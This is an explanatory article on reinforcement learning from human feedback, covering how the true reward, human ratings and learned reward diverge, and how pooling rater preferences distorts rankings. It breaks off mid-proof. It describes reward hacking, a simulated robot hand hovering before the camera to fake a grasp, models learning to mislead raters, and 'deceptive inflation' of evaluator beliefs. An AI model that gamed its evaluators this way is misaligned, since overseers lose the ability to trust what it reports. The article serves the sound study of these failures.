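# The three rewards in RLHF: what people want, what raters approve and what the reward model scores

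## What RLHF optimises: the true reward, the human rating and the learned score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system when its developers can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. People judge samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained this way.

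In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. This suits games, which come with a score, but most tasks don't have one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that approximates the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

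*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of asking people instead to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011; the name RLHF came later. A learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade. Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better clip, which took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict a reward from these choices, and the agent trained on the predictions. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

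In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general research programme. In their approach, a reward model learns what to achieve and an agent learns how to achieve it. The programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing one. They set aside the question of whose intentions the model should learn.

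### One run, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI training run that became the usual pattern for language models. The run turned GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next piece of internet text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here means the language model choosing its next words.

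To collect feedback, developers have the model write several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives good reasons for preferring comparisons to marks out of ten: putting two answers in order takes less effort than giving each an exact score, people do it more consistently, and the worse answer serves as a baseline for judging the better one.

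The next step turns pairs into a score. Developers take a language model, remove its last layer and add one that outputs a single number, so that this reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns $r(x,y)$. The raters supplied only choices, so the fitting needs an assumption about how hidden scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

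$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Given $n$ comparisons, with $y^w_i$ the winner and $y^l_i$ the loser of the $i$-th pair, the developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable:

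$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y^w_i) - r(x_i,y^l_i)\big)$$

If the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, that pair contributes −0.31 to the sum. If it scores the loser 1 point above the winner, the pair contributes −1.31, and fitting shifts the scores to reduce the loss.

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious. This correction is a sensible model of carelessness, but it does not address mistakes that most raters make in the same direction. Those mistakes appear in the data as a steady preference, and the reward model fits them like any other preference.

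In the last step the human raters drop out. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 further prompts without any human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), nudges the policy towards answers with higher scores. The objective, in the form that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it, is

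$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, \hat r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the initial policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first has moved from the second. It is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the initial policy would seldom have written.

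The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only near the answers it was trained on. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) says that one of the penalty's two functions is to keep the policy's outputs close to the reward model's training samples. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often drift into nonsensical text that scores well.

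The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty can and cannot do:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's initial probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's score, even when that score is wrong. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more these factors differ between answers with different scores.

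Some developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution above and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Liu and colleagues show that DPO still has an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for an answer and the old one's.

### Three rewards for the same answer

A single answer in an RLHF run can have three different values. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give each a symbol in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

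The true reward, $R^*$, is how well the answer meets the developers' or users' actual goal, for instance whether a program is correct. Wen and colleagues call it the oracle reward. The closest approximation is usually the judgement of a panel of experts with no time limit.

The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the rating or preference that a real evaluator gives, normally one person working under time pressure. Such evaluators take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which evaluators approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or flattering.

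The learned reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the number used in training, normally the output of a reward model fitted to human ratings.

Developers replace the true reward with human ratings, and human ratings with a learned score, to save time and money. One task in Wen and colleagues' study uses questions about passages of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the answer key comes from three to five people who could take as long as they liked over each question. Doing this for a whole training set would be too expensive, so developers use quick individual judgements. Even these are too slow for reinforcement learning. Judging a single answer to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts would take 1,550 hours at three minutes each, the limit Wen and colleagues set their evaluators on this task. The algorithm also needs new answers after every update.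 A reward model can score them as fast as the policy writes them.

The learned reward therefore has the weaknesses of the ratings and some of its own. Wen and colleagues found signs of weakness in the ratings. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, but its correctness barely improved.

Chaudhari and colleagues treat it as an assumption of RLHF that an "oracular reward" $R^*$ governs the feedback people give. That leaves only two levels rather than three, the reward in the rater's head and the model's estimate of it, so every error belongs to the estimate. This account is adequate when, for example, the goal is to make the user laugh, because the user's reaction is close to being the goal itself. It fails for a proof or a dosage, where a rater who approves a confident falsehood is mistaken about what matters. With only two levels, that mistake would have to count as a preference.

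Newer methods change where the reward comes from but do not remove the difficulty. Liu and colleagues describe training on AI feedback, in which a language model compares responses in place of a human rater, so its errors replace the rater's. They also describe training on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code, so no rater or reward model is needed. This method works only where a program can check the result, and Liu and colleagues regard RLHF as still necessary for tone, style and other matters of judgement.

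### Stages of training and levels of reward

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF differently. Their three main groups are challenges with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy, and a smaller group covers challenges with training the reward model and policy together. Within each group, they separate problems that better practice could solve within RLHF, such as mistakes raters make in haste, from fundamental ones, such as raters being open to persuasion.

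Casper and colleagues divide the problems by stage of work, whereas the three rewards are three values of one output. The two schemes often agree. For example, hasty or deceived raters are a feedback problem, and they pull the human reward away from the true one. But the schemes differ in one of Casper and colleagues' own examples, where an evaluator always values type A actions at 1. The evaluator values type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, because their merit goes unnoticed. B's average rating is therefore 4, but A wins 60% of direct comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit scores A about 0.4 higher than B. Casper and colleagues class this as a feedback problem because it comes from the form of the question. In terms of the three rewards, part of the error lies between the human reward and the learned one, because the evaluator's values put B first on average and the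 fitted score puts A first.

Their policy group doesn't correspond to any of the three rewards. Even when the reward model reproduces human judgement faithfully, a policy can do badly because it explored too little in training or because the prompts it meets in use differ from those it trained on. Leike and colleagues describe a related idea, the reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward its behaviour seems to optimise. These failures concern what the policy does with its score, so they leave open whether the score was right.

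Optimisation searches possible answers for those with a high learned reward. It finds both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. With the 32,000-token vocabulary that Chaudhari and colleagues cite for the LLaMA models, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token answers, and raters have compared only a tiny fraction of them. Many different reward functions fit those comparisons perfectly but disagree everywhere else. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains learned reward through the reward model's errors.

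### Two errors that add up

The distance between the score used in training and the true reward splits into two parts:

$$R^{\text{train}} - R^{*} \;=\; \big(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}\big) + \big(R^{\text{human}} - R^{*}\big)$$

The first bracket is the reward-model error and the second is the evaluation error. The decomposition is algebraically trivial, since the human reward cancels, but it is useful for deciding what to repair.

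Subtracting one reward from another requires a common scale, which comparisons do not supply. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry fit is just as good and training leads to the same policy, but every reward-model error goes up by 5. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem and rescaled their predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Even then, the units differ, because a point of Bradley-Terry reward is a one-unit change in the log-odds of winning a comparison, while a point on an answer key is the difference between wrong and right. Wen and colleagues avoid the problem on the human side by reducing both the true reward and the human reward to a yes or a no and counting how often they disagree.

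Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can give four answers to a question, and that we define all three rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | True reward | Human reward | Learned reward | Evaluation error | Reward-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and terse | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| B: correct and explained | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| C: wrong and confident | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
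| D: half right and padded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

Training towards the learned reward picks C, the only answer with no value. The raters rank B above C, but they overrate C so much that the reward model's bias towards confident answers is enough to put C first.

Repairing either level alone is enough. A perfect reward model would reproduce the human column, and training would pick B. If instead the raters were perfect and the reward model kept its errors, the learned rewards would be 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.8 for D, and training would settle on A or B.

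Comparing C with B shows why. C's lead of 0.2 in learned reward is the sum of a deficit of 1.0 in true reward, an advantage of 0.9 from the raters' errors and an advantage of 0.3 from the reward model's errors. Adding a constant to any column would not change these differences. C would lose if it lacked either advantage, so it makes little sense to ask which level caused the failure. This conclusion depends on the numbers. If the raters had given C 0.9 instead of 0.7, even a perfect reward model would have picked C, and only better rating could have helped.

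In practice, training shifts the probabilities of the answers rather than selecting a single one, and the KL penalty limits how far they shift. Suppose the initial policy gives each of the four answers a 25% chance. Under the exact solution, a penalty strength of 1 raises C's share to 29%, and a strength of 0.1 raises it to 66%. At the weaker penalty, the average learned reward rises from 0.725 to 0.85, while the average true reward falls from 0.625 to 0.22. The average human rating hardly changes, going from 0.65 to 0.66, so a developer would not see the fall in true reward from either the learned score or the human ratings.

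Averages mislead in another way. The learned reward exceeds the true one by an average of only 0.1 over the four answers, but by 0.9 for C, the answer that training picks. Liu and colleagues make the point generally. They write the true utility as the learned reward plus an error, and observe that the error that matters is the one at the output the optimiser selects. (They describe the dangerous errors as large and positive, but in their equation an overrated answer has a negative error.) A reward model that predicts held-out comparisons well may still be wrong about the very outputs that training will lead the policy to produce.

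### What stands in for the true reward

All this assumed a column of true rewards, which nobody has. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that RLHF aims to improve performance as measured by the true reward, but in practice one can only verify a rise in the estimated reward, which may mean little where the estimate is inaccurate. Every study of these errors therefore needs a substitute for the true reward, and the choice of substitute determines which error the study can detect.

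The most common way to evaluate RLHF is to collect more human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by asking contractors which outputs they preferred, and the contractors chose the largest InstructGPT over the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of cases. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the reward model had captured more than the tastes of the original raters, but weak evidence about errors in the ratings themselves, since new raters working under the same conditions may well make the same mistakes. Casper and colleagues object to the practice in general because training and evaluation both rely on human approval, so their failures will be correlated.

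Simulated raters let researchers detect reward-model error separately from rater error. Alongside their human experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic rater, a program that always preferred whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying game or robotics task. This rater makes no evaluation errors, so if the agent does badly at the task, rater error isn't the cause. Open-ended text has no game score, so researchers can replace the rater with a large reward model, called a gold reward model, and treat its scores as the truth. The difference between its scores and those of the reward model under test then measures only reward-model error, not the mistakes human raters would have made.

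One can also compare the learned reward with an outside measure, without using human ratings. Leike and colleagues reproduce such a result from an Atari game, where a new agent trained against a frozen reward model. The predicted reward climbed while the actual game score collapsed. A plot of those two quantities shows the total error, but not how much came from the ratings and how much from the reward model's failure to match them.

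To separate the three rewards, a study needs all three values for the same outputs. In practice, this means using tasks with a gold label, such as an answer key or a test suite. Wen and colleagues used the reading questions described above and a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test. Labels like these make evaluation error measurable, but they define a narrower goal than what people want. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests don't cover. An answer key would also give A and B in the example the same mark, although a user who wanted to understand the answer would have good reason to prefer B.

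## Raters who want different things: one reward for many goals

Raters judge the same answer differently, partly because they want different things and partly because developers give them different instructions. The invented example above left out these differences by giving each answer a single human reward. Developers usually still pool all the raters' comparisons and fit one reward function to them.

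### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose people who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75% on both. They also looked at how well candidates answered sensitive prompts, and asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. Of the 19 contractors who filled in an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%.

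OpenAI changed its priorities between training InstructGPT and evaluating it. For the training data, it told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except when one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical or legal advice. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training the model to refuse requests would have meant difficult design decisions, which they left for later. When a prompt told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. A reward model that matched the training labels perfectly would probably have rewarded this obedience.

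Smaller instructions may also have affected the model's behavior. OpenAI asked the contractors to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Contractors who supplied training data agreed with one another on the better answer 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group that supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time, although its members had taken no screening test. In an earlier summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a rate in the seventies is not a sign of unusually poor raters.

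### Noise and disagreement about the goal

You can't tell from an agreement rate why raters disagree. Suppose one answer in every pair is better by everybody's standards, and each rater picks the worse one by accident 16% of the time. Two raters will then agree 73% of the time. They will also agree 73% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but 16% of raters have the opposite taste on every question, or if raters are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

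Asking the same rater twice would help to separate mistakes from differences in aims. A rater who made a mistake will often choose differently the second time, while one with different aims will tend to choose the same way. Recording who made each comparison also helps, since differences in aims should show up across a rater's answers. OpenAI could do little of this because, to limit cost, it had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since repeated labels could show where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone.

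The prompts suggest roughly where the disagreement came from. Of those used to train the reward model, 7.7% asked for opinionated content, 6.9% involved sensitive content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. Even if the contractors had split evenly on all of these, such prompts would account for only about 8 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement. Most of the disagreement must have come from ordinary requests, where carelessness and differences of taste over length, tone or detail are both plausible causes.

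If the disagreement is noise, it can average out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for a case where an answer's value to a rater is its average value plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value. Disagreement about the goal breaks the assumption that the distribution is the same for every answer, since a blunt answer may divide raters who all find a bland one acceptable.

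### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They imagine a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The company asks them which replies they find helpful, and RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

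Let $z$ be the hidden context and $u(a,z)$ the value of answer $a$ in that context. The comparisons contain only the share of contexts in which one answer beats another:

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

with ties counting as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the usual Bradley-Terry reward to such data ranks the answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to how many rivals each voter ranks below it.

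The reason is visible in the condition that the best fit must satisfy. For every answer $a$, the wins that the model predicts have to add up to the wins in the data:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every other answer, so the answer with more actual wins in total must end up with the higher score.

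Suppose, then, that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. These are the shares of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column:

| | over A | over B | over C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

The pooled reward ranks B first, even though a majority of raters rank A first. With C's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. No set of scores can reproduce the whole table, because raters choose A over B exactly as often as they choose A over C, which would require equal scores for B and C, yet every rater prefers B to C. The best fit predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when only 40% do.

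If C is left out, A beats B by 60 to 40 and the pooled reward puts A first. The order of A and B depends on whether the raters also saw a third answer that none of them ranked first. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. Ouyang and colleagues trained on every pair within each ranking, but the answers came from a language model, which writes some kinds of answer far more often than others.

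The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A claim to rank the answers A, C, B, the sums become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A wins. Users who rate a product they depend on might have a stake in the result, though a contractor paid by the hour may not.

### A test with helpful and harmless ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which each item is a conversation with two possible replies. Raters judged which reply was more helpful and honest for half of the items, and which was more harmless for the other half. A reward model trained on both halves receives no label showing which question the rater was answering.

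In the original data it could often guess, because the harmlessness raters had mostly seen prompts written to provoke harmful replies. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, it agreed with the rater 63% of the time. The researchers then trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both.

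The test used 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a chatbot's safety training. One prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. In each pair, one reply was safe and the other complied with the request. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the unsafe reply higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of held-out helpfulness comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the reply that people had chosen.

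| Labels used in training | What the model gives each reply | Helpfulness accuracy | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | One score | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Helpfulness only | One score | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Both | One score | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Both | A range (mean-and-variance version), compared by its average | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Both | The same range, compared by its low end | 66.4% | 20.3% |
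| Both | A range (categorical version), compared by its average | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Both | The same range, compared by its low end | 66.2% | 13.4% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone rarely scored a jailbroken reply higher than the other reply in the pair, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. Pooling the labels restored most of the helpfulness accuracy, and the model then scored the jailbroken reply higher in 47 of the 187 pairs.

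As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. The range widens where the labels conflict. Comparing replies by their average score brought no improvement, but comparing them by a pessimistic score, the first percentile of each range, cut the number of jailbroken preferences to 25 in the best case. The ranges also show that the data contain a conflict. In the mean-and-variance version, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in score for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for both together.

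The experiment shows convincingly that pooling two criteria can make a reward model favour harmful replies. It is weaker evidence about chatbots in use, because the researchers trained no policy on these rewards and had relabelled the data to make the conflict harder to detect. Using the pessimistic score is also a value judgement, because a bad rating on any one criterion comes close to a veto. That is sensible for dangerous requests but less so for a frank answer that some users dislike and others need.

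### Is the pooled ranking an error?

In the example with A, B and C, the reward model predicts that most raters will choose B over A, but most choose A. Better fitting won't remove this reward-model error, because one score per answer cannot represent what this group of raters prefers.

It is harder to say whether the policy should favour A. It should under majority rule, but B has the better average rank, since everybody puts B first or second and 40% of raters put A last. A third standard is total benefit, which depends on how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar case in which 60% of people value the first answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while nearly everyone values the second at 3. The first answer has both the majority and the higher average value, 6 against 2.8, but the pooled reward ranks the second higher.

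Comparisons can't always show which answer has the higher average value to raters. If half of the raters prefer A and half prefer B, the data look the same whichever half cares more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They don't treat average value as obviously the right standard, and they warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

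Evaluation error is harder to define here than in the earlier table, because each rater may be accurately reporting which answer serves them best. There is no single true reward for the ratings to deviate from until someone decides how to weigh the raters' interests.

### A compromise, a vote or a different target

There are practical reasons to use a single reward. If an assistant gives everyone the same answer, an option like B may be a good choice because nobody ranks it last. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth almost as well as those of their own raters. But all these contractors came from the same two suppliers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that their contractors are the right source of preferences,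 and they consider it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once. When a text affects a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to raters from that group.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that pooling is already a way of combining preferences, and an opaque one. They want developers to draw on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision, when choosing whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the replies. In one example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. They also cite Arrow's theorem, which bears on the trouble with C. Arrow proved that a rule must make one person a dictator if it turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group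 ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options only by how individuals order those two. Avoiding dictators and vetoes therefore requires some sensitivity to third options, which isn't peculiar to the Borda count.

Conitzer and colleagues' practical suggestions include choosing raters as one would choose a citizens' assembly, and letting a model give different answers to a controversial question at different times. They expect such methods to be fairer, catch more mistakes and win wider acceptance. As their own example shows, the theory doesn't determine which rule is right, but if developers choose a rule openly, people can at least ask them to defend it.

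In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a sum of preferences may track neither welfare nor what is acceptable. They also argue that current methods confuse a judgement about one norm with an overall preference. For example, a contractor who marks a reply as more harmless is applying one criterion, and may not want that reply at all.

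Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. The Pell Grant case supports this view, because a good admissions adviser mentions financial aid to students who may need it, regardless of how other customers vote. But people who disagree about answers may also disagree about the role, for instance about when a good assistant should refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look to agreement-based methods for such conflicts, and they present their proposal as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument.

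Personalisation avoids some of the conflict. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* proposes a reward model that infers a hidden variable for each user and scores answers accordingly. In the example, 60% of people could then receive A and the rest B, so everyone gets their first choice. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be improved for one group without making another worse off. This rules out C, which everyone ranks below B, but it doesn't decide between A and B.

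A personal reward has two limits. First, the answer one user gets can affect other people, as Ouyang and colleagues point out when they consider separate models for separate groups. Second, some disagreements are about facts rather than goals. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model names Jacob Zuma and another names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater prefers the second answer. A rater who chose Zuma would have been wrong, and a personal reward could preserve the mistake.

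### Writing the goal down first

A developer can also state the goal before collecting any judgements. OpenAI did this in its instructions to contractors, which included the rule for trading helpfulness against harm. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the written text a larger role. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, people write a list of principles, called the "constitution", and a language model revises its answers to fit principles drawn from the list. The principles also guide the AI feedback that trains the reward model.

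Developers can check ratings against a written goal. If the goal puts truthfulness first and a rater prefers a pleasant falsehood, the rating is a mistake by that standard, and developers don't have to average it in with the others. Outsiders can also object to a written goal, which is hard to do when the goal exists only as thousands of pooled choices.

Someone still has to write the text. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they wrote their first constitution in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes, and Conitzer and colleagues treat deciding who contributes to such a document as another social choice problem. Applying the text also takes judgement. OpenAI's instructions told contractors to use their best judgement where the criteria conflicted, and two careful readers can weigh "much more helpful" against "slightly less truthful" differently. Hidden context can also return if a model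 judges one pair by a principle about honesty and the next by a principle about harm. If the reward model is trained only on the answers and the verdicts, the principle behind each verdict is hidden, as the raters' criteria were in the pooled HH-RLHF data.

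## The robot hand that only looked as if it grasped

Raters who all want the same thing can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see what happened. The best-known example comes from a project in which people taught simulated robots by comparing video clips. In one task, a robot had to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

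A flat video gives little sense of depth, so a hand hovering in front of an object can look almost the same as a hand closed around it. The evaluators mistook hovering for grasping. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would also have given the fake grasp a high score, so their mistake is enough to explain the failure without any error in the reward model.

The developers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to estimate depth. OpenAI says this dealt with the problem, but gives no figures for how often the robot only appeared to grasp the object before or after the change. The case is a clear anecdote. The fix changed what evaluators saw, and it depended on somebody first noticing that the robot wasn't grasping the object.

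Christiano and colleagues took other precautions against missing information. They told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip, gave them a "can't tell" button for clips that were hard to evaluate, and discarded the comparisons marked that way. They also removed a penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from the robots' original reward functions, because a human supervisor cannot see torque. These measures work when someone knows that something is out of sight, but an evaluator who believes the robot is holding the object has no reason to press "can't tell".

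### What the evaluator sees and what the evaluator believes

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem mathematically. They expect it to grow as AI systems do more work in the background. ChatGPT, for example, could already read web pages that its users never saw, and users could still give its answers a thumbs up or down. The theory is about evaluators who see too little. It doesn't cover raters who misjudge what they see in full, or reward models that lack information the raters had.

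Let $s$ be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and let $G(s)$ be its return, the total reward by the evaluator's own goals. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a video or a log, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which attempt $s'$ could have produced it. The evaluator then judges the attempt by its believed return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

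Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, a fake one is worth 0, and the evaluator is 95% sure that a certain picture shows a real grasp. Every attempt that produces this picture has a believed return of 0.95, whether or not the robot is holding anything.

In the terms used so far, $G$ is the true reward for a whole attempt and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the human reward. Evaluators choose between attempts according to the Bradley-Terry model, with believed returns as the scores. Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for missing information, so with unlimited comparisons the learned reward becomes $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant. Training therefore favours the policy $\pi$ with the highest average believed return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, rather than the highest average true return, $J(\pi)$.

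Lang and colleagues split the evaluation error into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

$E^{+}$ is the overestimation error and $E^{-}$ is the underestimation error. A bar over either symbol means its average over a policy's attempts.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and average believed return are both higher. This means it looks better to the evaluator but also misleads them more. The definition does not require the AI system to intend anything.

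A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower average true return. It gives the evaluator a fuller picture but does worse at its task. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed, but there would be no time to discuss the next steps.

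### What a suboptimal policy must show

Suppose policy $\pi^{*}$ is best by true return but not by believed return, and policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is best by believed return but not by true return. Lang and colleagues prove that $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with $\pi^{*}$. They assume that the same events always produce the same observation, that evaluators compare believed returns as described above, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for the reward it learns. The evaluator's beliefs don't have to be reasonable, but they can't depend on which policy is being trained.

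The proof is short. For every attempt, $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^{+} - E^{-}$. Averaging this over each policy and subtracting one result from the other gives

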